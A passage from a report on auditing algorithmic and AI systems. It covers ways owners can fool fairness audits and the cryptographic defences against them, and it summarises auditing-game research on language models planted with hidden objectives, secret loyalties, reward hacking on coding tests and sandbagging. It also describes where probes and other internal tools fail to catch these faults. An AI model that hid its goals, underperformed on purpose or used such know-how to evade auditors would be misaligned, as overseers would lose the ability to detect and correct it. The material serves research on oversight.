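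An owner can also answer every query honestly and then switch to another model. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it is within a stated margin of the gap for every model in the known model class that gives the recorded answers. Such an estimate stays accurate after any switch within that class that the auditor could not detect by repeating the old queries. Their method of eliminating candidate models meets this standard, but random sampling does not.

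Suppose the lender's possible customers are a fixed list of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the regulator queries 3,500 of each at random. It finds a 12-point gap in approval rates, which is a good estimate for the current model. The lender then switches to a model that keeps the 7,000 recorded answers but approves all the remaining men and refuses all the remaining women. The approval rate rises to 89% for men and falls to 20% for women, so the gap is now 69 points. If the regulator repeats its 7,000 queries, it will get the same answers.

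The lender can do this only with a flexible enough model. A linear model could not treat the other 13,000 people this way without changing some of the recorded answers too. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied the opposite extreme, a class of models that can produce any combination of decisions. They prove that the possible gaps after the audit then cover a range of width

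2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried)

If the regulator queries 35% of each group, the width is 1.3, or 130 points, and the gap could be anywhere from 69 points in favour of men to 61 points in favour of women. The width depends only on how many people in each group the regulator queries, so no method of choosing them narrows the range more than random sampling does. To estimate the gap to within plus or minus 5 points, the regulator would have to query 95% of both groups. These results also hold if the regulator does not know the model class, because it cannot rule out any combination of decisions.

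How serious this is in practice depends on the model. Godinot and colleagues tried 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three data sets, each time querying a random 10% of the people. On COMPAS and a data set about adults' incomes, the configurations that predicted best left almost no room for manipulation. But on the income data, the most flexible configurations left a range of nearly 2, where 2 is the widest possible. In most cases, a dishonest owner could choose the most manipulable configuration and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

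That figure is the accuracy an owner loses by having a model that is hard to audit. It compares the most accurate model of each kind, and leaves out the accuracy the owner would lose by cheating, that is, by switching to a heavily biased model. To make that switch, the lender in the example would have to refuse 3,640 women whom its current model approves and lend to 2,080 men whom it currently refuses.

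Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far such an unrestricted owner can widen the gap even if the auditor chooses the best possible queries. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the owner would reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, B the number of queries, and s the size of the larger group. The gap can grow by at least

(N − B)/s

For the lender, N is 3,200 refused men plus 5,600 approved women, or 8,800. After 7,000 queries, the gap can still grow by 18 points, to 30. This is consistent with the theorem that no choice of queries beats random sampling, because the total range is still 130 points. Using queries to limit growth in the gap leaves more room for changes in favour of women.

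A regulator could hardly hold the lender to 18 points, because it would have to query only refused men and approved women. It would need to know the decisions before asking, and the sample would be useless for estimating the current gap. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample has equal numbers from both groups and estimates the gap to within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, by their formula, the lender's gap could still grow by at least 47 points, compared with 57 for a random sample.

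They found much smaller changes in experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, because those models cannot assign an arbitrary decision to each person. With logistic regression on COMPAS, about 50 queries left very little room for manipulation. An auditor can rely on this only if the owner uses the declared type of model. The lender could keep a simple model for show and run a different one together with a table of the regulator's queries and the answers it gave.

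All these results concern a single audit. If the regulator drew a new random sample after the switch, it could measure the 69-point gap as easily as it had measured the 12-point one. The lender's best response would be to recognise the new audit and switch back in time.

### Hiding which answers count

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a protocol meant to stop an owner from falsifying only the answers that the auditor will use. The two sides agree on a long list of cases. The owner runs the model on all of them and sends the auditor a short code that commits the owner to the answers without revealing them. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random sample through private information retrieval, in which the auditor sends an encrypted request and the owner computes an encrypted reply without learning which answer it contains. The auditor learns only the answers in the sample,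 so the owner reveals no more than in an ordinary audit.

The cryptography takes little computing time. When the answers take up 128 kilobytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions, one lookup takes about a millisecond. With 8 gigabytes of answers, it takes 3.6 seconds. The owner also has to run the model on the whole list instead of just the sample.

To catch false answers, the auditor includes some "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. One false answer to a canary exposes the fraud. The researchers calculated the chance of detection for an owner who has to hide half of its model's gap, assuming 50 canaries and an 80% chance that the owner fails to recognise each one. These are three of their seven cases:

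| Data and groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection depends on the share of answers that are false, which doubles or nearly doubles in each case because the calculation assumes a cautious owner. In an ordinary audit, the owner can remove exactly half the gap and be sure of passing. A hidden sample may by chance show a larger gap than the full list does, so a cautious owner leaves a safety margin. In all seven cases, the margin needed for an 80% chance of passing was larger than the permitted gap, so the calculation has the owner remove the gap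 entirely. An owner who accepted roughly an even chance of failing could falsify the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, with no extra risk from the canaries. The theorem behind the protocol shows that a certain number of false answers is enough to pass, but does not prove that an owner needs that many.

The owner also knows the whole list, so it could treat everyone on the list fairly and everyone else as before, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently during official tests. The canaries give some protection because their answers come from the ordinary service, but only if the auditor has enough of them. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the owner runs the model on encrypted queries that the owner can't read. This takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

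### Proving facts about a secret model

An owner can rule out switching models after the audit by committing to one beforehand, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains. The owner publishes a code computed from the model and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, and the owner cannot feasibly find a second model that matches it. The owner then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model has some property, such as a certain accuracy on given data, and reveals nothing else. After the audit, the owner can attach a proof to every decision to show that the committed model made it.

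If the lender did this, a refused applicant could check that the score came from the audited model. The proof would not cover a loan officer's decision to overrule the score.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested such a proof on real US mortgage applications from 2022. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the approval gap for each batch in under four seconds, or about two minutes in total. The combined gap was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap across all the test data. Proofs of calibration, which measures how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, took about 15 seconds per batch. Two other designs failed at this scale. One added up all the applications at once, and its numbers became too large after a few thousand. The other added them in stages but did not compile in a reasonable time.

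The prototype lacks some protections against fraud. It does not yet have a separate commitment to the model's weights. It also chooses the sample using a fixed, published string instead of fresh public randomness, so a bank could work out beforehand which applications would be sampled. The researchers tested only one type of model, and boosted trees would need custom work.

A proof can be valid even when the data are bad, because it shows only that the calculation is correct. Uddin and colleagues discovered this when the software read a placeholder code in the mortgage records as a real value, which distorted both the proofs and the gap. They fixed the problem by publishing rules for cleaning the data.

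A bank could instead run the audit inside secure hardware, a protected part of a computer whose manufacturer vouches for the program it runs. Uddin and colleagues say that this is faster and simpler today than using zero-knowledge proofs, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, whereas zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematical assumptions. Researchers have broken Intel's version of secure hardware with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

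Neither approach helps if the owner sees the audit data before committing to a model. Luck and colleagues show that such an owner can create training data that produce a model tailored to the audit. In one experiment, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. All the proofs were valid because the committed model did perform well on the audit data. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the manipulation. Of nine published schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, although for three of these the papers gave too little detail to be sure.

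A proof of honest training would not prevent this attack, because the owner does train the model honestly, but on manipulated data. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for further proofs about the data and weights. This can establish facts about a model's origins that queries cannot.

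Luck and colleagues recommend that the owner commit to the model before the auditor draws test data, which should be independent of the model and its training data. They prove that a model that passes such an audit also has the audited property on new data from the same distribution, up to a small error. The auditor can't reuse test data that the owner has largely learned, so each audit needs a fresh sample.

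The guarantee still covers only data like the auditor's. Suppose the hidden condition appears in one in 100,000 of the auditor's applications but one in ten real ones. The lender could commit to the dangerous model, pass an honest audit and prove that the same model made every later decision.

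## What access to a model's internals adds

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for signs of a fault inside the model, without needing a query that triggers it. To measure how much this helps, researchers run "auditing games", in which one group plants a fault in a language model and another tries to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can score the investigators.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game of this kind. The model's secret goal was to get high scores from the program that graded its answers during training. Three of the four teams of human investigators discovered this goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had varying levels of access, and asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty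 Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Sparse autoencoders, one of the internal tools described below, helped to reveal the goal. But the teams used several techniques, and four teams and one model are too few to show how much each technique or kind of access contributed.

Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can repeat it many times with different tools.

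### The main internal tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, an auditor records the activations while the model plays an honest character, and again while it plays a dishonest one. The auditor then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

high for the dishonest recordings and low for the honest ones, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. The same formula then gives a score for any new text. Even if a probe recovered an applicant's sex from the lender's model, the model might not use that information.

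Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the auditor to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large list. A language model then labels each feature, for example as "programming errors", and the auditor reads the labels of the most active ones.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. An auditor might take the difference between the activations on honest and dishonest prompts, add it to the activations while the model writes an answer, and compare that answer with the one the model gives without steering.

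Further training, which changes the model's weights, can test for hidden ability. Training on one correct solution may greatly improve a model that is holding back, but it should help little if the model can't do the task.

Newer tools turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents with such a tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

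### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared many tools on the same 14 faults. They trained each fault into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in four ways, which gave 56 models. Some models flattered their users, some invented citations about AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely disclosed these faults when asked.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the fault. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since a developer who received ten possible faults from a real auditor would have to check them all. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. One set was ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool to it. Five of the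 added tools used the model's activations.

These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
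| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access, but they use kinds of prompting that a public product may not allow. A chatbot normally receives a conversation with markers that separate the user's messages from its own. In text completion, the auditor leaves out the markers and lets the model continue raw text. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or "prefill" the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't do any of this, because the company's software adds the markers. Two auditors with "black-box access" may therefore have very different chances of finding the same fault.

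The helper model mattered as much as the kind of prompting. It wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the investigator the results. Without it, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Most of the gain came from models that acquired their faults through training on documents describing them. On these models, text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of investigations. The gains were much smaller on models trained on example conversations. A model recently trained on documents about its fault may well produce a similar document when it continues raw text, so faults with a different origin could be harder to find this way.

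The internal tools helped on only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group that was easiest to audit. They made little difference on a second group and lowered the success rate on the other two, by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

Tools that use the model's internals made a large difference for some individual faults. One of the easier models argued against AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 investigations with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it also found it in 15 with either text completion or prefilling, if it had the helper.

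Another fault was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped find it. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on the model.

### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

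Some tools produced accurate clues but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues attributed this partly to the agent not using the tools. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools drew agents away from better methods. Agents that read Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only ordinary chat, and they spent many of those questions on ideas from the transcripts. They caught a model agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for agents with only ordinary chat, but found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering models towards honesty harmed the investigations more,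 because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those instead.

The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but recognising the right explanation is much easier than thinking of it, and the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

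These results therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator using it. A more capable agent or a human expert might make better use of the same evidence.

### When the model explains itself

A tool that reads a model's activations may seem useful only because nobody has asked the model the right question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by varying what the models would reveal. Its 720 small models were trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule.

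An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict the others. These are the shares of decisions it predicted correctly:

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
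| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| No agent: a program that assumes a simple decision tree | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

If the model was truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, gradients gave the agent a modest advantage, and the other internal tools did not reliably help.

Gradients helped because they show how much each fact affects the decision. Several other tools gave readings that depended mainly on which fact was being measured, and hardly at all on whether the rule used that fact. A probe has the same weakness when it can recover an applicant's sex from a model that ignores it.

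The method in the last row of the table required no access to the models' internals. It generated many decision trees that fitted the ten known decisions and predicted each new case by a vote among them. When the explanations were false, it did almost as well as the best gradient method. So an auditor who knows what form a rule takes may gain little from seeing inside the model.

The gradient method's advantage was about 10 percentage points when the agent saw only three decisions, and it narrowed as the agent saw more. The agent couldn't choose which cases to see. An auditor who can change one fact at a time may need gradients even less. That would fit the stroke study, where having the weights barely improved the surrogates.

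### Training as a test of hidden ability

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model performs below its real ability in a test. The model's wrong answers may look like honest mistakes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a game in which investigators received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging, and on which tests. Two of them were, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on a test of computer hacking. Their makers could switch the models' full ability back on, which proved that it was still there.

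In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours and access to the weights. They could build probes but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin for each would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. They judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

The investigators had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Some prompts raised honest models' scores as much as sandbagging models' scores, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes helped.

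The investigators' deception probes pointed to Cedar, which had unusually high scores on many tests. But the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on them, partly because the probes also raised false alarms. One honest model set off its probe by overusing double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. Another looked suspicious because the investigators had compared its scores with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe did not react even when the investigators told Oak to underperform, so they rightly disregarded that probe.

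After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have seemed suspicious. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing an unethical request, so an investigator could easily have concluded that it was sandbagging too.

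In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. For a given test, they repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution written by a stronger model and measured how much its score improved. This always raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with its full ability switched on, and the investigators correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test, and training it on other tests did not improve its hacking. They therefore withdrew their earlier, correct verdict on Oak and finished with two of the five models correctly identified.

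The researchers later ran the missing test, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Switching its hidden ability back on had raised the score by only 13 points, so a large part of the gain seems to have been ordinary improvement. Honest models can improve this way too, and one stayed under suspicion because it gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models learned to win nearly every time, because the opponent always replied the same way and a model only had to memorise one winning game.

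Training on a single correct example was therefore enough to restore the sandbagging models' abilities, but a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Someone who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. An auditor can do it without understanding the model's activations, but needs permission to train the model and a correct solution to train it on.

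Open-ended work, such as research, may have no correct solution. A model might also perform well on its training tasks but still hold back on others, as Oak did when the investigators trained it on the wrong tests. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goals.

### Matching the access to the fault

In these experiments, ordinary chat was enough to find faults that appear in most conversations, such as flattery. Finding faults that appear only with certain users or subjects required widely varied prompts and freedom over their format. Tools for inspecting the models' internals could suggest a subject to investigate, and gradients helped when the auditor had few queries and the model's explanations of itself were not truthful. Permission to train the models helped most in finding hidden abilities.

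Some faults are easier to find by looking outside the model. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed narrow hidden loyalties that inspecting the training data revealed.

All of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, and the way they planted them affects the results. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using several training methods adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirks 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on them, but 16.3% of the time in models that acquired them another way. A benchmark that used only one training method could make the same tool look good or bad, depending on which method it used.

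The internal tools also generally worked best when the researchers could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. An auditor of a commercial model may not have an earlier version, and even if one is available, a fault that was there from the start would be in both.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that they had become worse at general conversation and reasoning. They then trained the same rules into fresh copies with a gentler method. A simple tool for translating activations into words tended to become more useful in the copies whose general abilities recovered most, so the original damage may have made the tool look worse than it is.

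The damage does not always have that effect. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a model that answered medical questions. For racial bias, internal tools revealed more about the bias in models that kept more of their medical accuracy. For bias about sex, the tools revealed less in models that kept more of their conversational ability. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the damage by assuming that real faults are either easier or harder to find than planted ones.

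In the same experiment, all three internal tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped to uncover the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Queries alone worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, so how easy a fault is to find depends partly on whether the model mentions it.

Few experiments have tested internal tools on faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model wrongly described the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names were apparently the cause.

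Karvonen and colleagues then asked an agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. They gave it the conversation and, in some runs, one of three internal tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or the tool that describes activations in sentences. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted faults.

A planted fault often shows up in the activations as a subject unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word the model has learned to protect, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was visible in the prompt. The internal tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tool that writes sentences did so clearly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

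This does not rule out every internal method, because Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that read activations but not steering or gradients. They also chose behaviours whose causes they could establish by editing a prompt, so an auditor with black-box access could have run the same edits and found the answers. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test without saying so. But the auditor would then have no independent way to check whether the tool was right.

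## How much access different claims need

Access to a model's internals helps auditors find some faults but not others, and researchers dispute whether a serious audit requires it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough, and listed five limitations. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. Companies have a stake in the answer. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed that some other method, such as input/output auditing, would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

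### Five limitations and five replies

O'Neil agrees with three of the limitations but thinks that they don't matter to an auditor.

An auditor with black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately, such as the lender's fraud filter and its credit model. O'Neil replies that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the system should find the faulty part.

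Black-box methods of explaining decisions are also unreliable. According to Casper and colleagues, they often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. O'Neil answers that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that auditors should test for harm instead.

Finally, black-box audits give developers little help with repairs. Developers can mainly train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil thinks an auditor who also made repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

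The last reply is about who should be paid for repairs, but an auditor can identify a cause and leave the repair to someone else. Some legal questions are also about causes. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract had a right to know how the firm had used their data, and a test for harm would not have shown this.

The other two limitations concern what black-box audits can find. Casper and colleagues argue that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant and miss failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. O'Neil uses all the available historical data, rather than invented inputs, to see how the system treated real people. By Casper and colleagues' definitions, such records are outside-the-box access, which they also recommend. Part of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of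 "black-box".

The rest of this disagreement comes from the two sides having different systems in mind. A lender or a hospital has years of decisions on file, and a large gap between groups will show up in them. A new general-purpose model has no such records before release. Even after release, records of ordinary use may contain no jailbreaks, because attackers search for inputs that other people never send.

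Black-box tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass simple tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. O'Neil does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests.

The two sides disagree here. Suppose the lender's model deducts ten points for a career break, but hardly any current applicants have had one, so the records show no gap year after year. Then the lender buys a bank with many customers who have returned to work after having children, and the model starts refusing them. O'Neil's method would find the gap at the next audit, but an auditor who had sent invented applications or examined the weights could have found the deduction before it hurt anyone. The lender can still reconsider the people it refused, but a later audit can't undo the harm if a model helps somebody make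 a biological weapon. An auditor therefore needs to know more about a system's reasoning when it would be worse to find a fault late.

Casper and colleagues also point out that developers who know the tests can change how the model answers them, and O'Neil does not reply to this. Companies can manipulate records too. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) cites a result by Fukuchi and colleagues that a company can give an auditor a data sample that passes a fairness test and looks no different from an honest one. O'Neil's audits therefore depend on the company's honesty, or on a regulator's power to check the data at their source.

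Le Merrer and Tredan write that auditors can use black-box methods on any system, but that these methods take many queries and are easy to manipulate. If a company discloses more, such as the type of model it uses, the auditor needs fewer queries but has to trust the disclosure. Le Merrer and Tredan conclude that auditors need outside means of verifying what companies disclose, such as a legal right to access data on the companies' servers.

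### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model, and that some need more. An auditor who sees only the training data or procedure can find suspicious choices, but can't tell how the finished system behaves.

One of their examples is Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its ranking objectives weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the objective early on could have asked the company to justify it, but would have had to observe the feed to measure the objective's effect.

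An auditor can also run black-box tests before a system is released, and reuse them when the developer replaces the model. Testing human recruiters in the same way would mean gathering them all and hoping they judged the test applications honestly. However, an owner who recognises the auditor can make the system answer differently, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that an AI system's answers in a black-box audit are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice.

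### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test to work out what else an auditor needs. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. As in a trial, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption. The auditor can err by condemning a system that complies or by clearing one that does not.

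Suppose the law allows the lender to approve men at a rate up to 5 percentage points higher than women. The true rates are 68% and 56%. The regulator submits the applications of 100 men and 100 women, drawn at random from real applicants, and happens to find a gap of exactly 12 points. If the regulator drew many such samples, the standard deviation of the measured gap would be

√((0.68 × 0.32 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 100) = 0.068, or 6.8 points

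Suppose first that the regulator presumes compliance and accepts a 5% risk of condemning a lender that is exactly at the limit. A measured gap will be more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true one about 5% of the time. The regulator can therefore condemn the lender only if the measured gap is above 5 + 1.645 × 6.8, or 16.2 points, and this lender passes because its measured gap is not that large.

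If the regulator instead presumes non-compliance, the lender has to prove that it complies, and the 5% becomes the risk of clearing a lender whose true gap is exactly at the limit. The lender now fails on the same evidence, because passing requires a measured gap below 5 − 1.645 × 6.8, or −6.2 points. The model would have to approve women in the sample at a rate more than 6.2 points higher than men.

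Larger samples make both tests more useful:

| Applications per group | Presuming compliance: chance of catching a 12-point gap | Presuming non-compliance: chance of clearing a lender with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

A lender close to the limit needs far more evidence to pass. If its true gap is 4 points, it would need about 51,000 applications per group for a 95% chance of passing.

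The presumption also affects how much a company will disclose. If the regulator presumes compliance, a company can pass without providing evidence, so it has a reason to provide as little as possible. Presuming non-compliance gives the company a reason to disclose more, because it fails if it provides no evidence. Cen and Alur suggest shifting the burden of proof to the company where the auditor's would otherwise be too heavy, but they don't recommend one presumption for every audit.

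Some evidence is impossible to obtain even when the burden of proof shifts to the developer. By the 3/m rule, a developer would need about three billion random tests without a failure to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion uses. A law that required this would in effect ban the system, unless the regulator accepted another kind of argument.

### New York's hiring law

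New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires an independent auditor to compare how often an automated hiring tool selects people of different sexes, ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The auditor must normally use historical data, and may use other data, such as invented applicants, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit.

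As Cen and Alur point out, the rules do not specify the null hypothesis. A statistically significant result can only be evidence against the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data usually won't produce a significant result. An employer who took the rule literally might never finish the audit. Presuming fairness also rewards employers for supplying little data. The rules do not specify what period the data must cover, and they let employers leave out some of their data if they disclose the omission.

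The rules also forbid auditors from inferring an applicant's sex or ethnicity. Auditors have to leave out applicants who did not state this information, so even an employer with a long history may have too few usable records. In that case, the auditor needs to create test applicants and run them through the tool, which requires black-box access. The rules do not specify how to create test applicants, and different choices could lead to very different results.

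Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fair tool, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Cen and Alur acknowledge that their framework does not solve this problem.

They see no clear need for more than black-box access in these audits, as long as the auditor knows the mix of applicants, because the law concerns outcomes, not the reasons for them. They and O'Neil largely agree about this kind of audit.

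### Proposed levels for general-purpose models

Auditors of general-purpose models usually negotiate their access with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, with the model's reasoning and output scores; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
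| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals; safety records; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, staff and relevant records | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

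The paper describes these costs as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected AAL-3 and AAL-4 for 2027 at the earliest.

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they can uncover carelessness, such as a company reporting only its favourable test results, but they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. The paper recommends that auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the company.

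*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels (ALs), which cover access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, read its reasoning, switch off its filters and test a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. At AL2, they can also see output probabilities and train the model on their own data. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients.

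All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, the period given as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The paper calls AL1 current "best practice", but companies have often allowed much less time than that. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The paper reports no known cases, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

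The two schemes use similar labels for different things. An audit at AAL-2 takes months, while an evaluation at AL2 could take four weeks. Anyone who reads that an audit was at "level 2" needs to know which scale the auditor used.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This power is separate from those of the lender's regulator, which can see source code only as a last resort.

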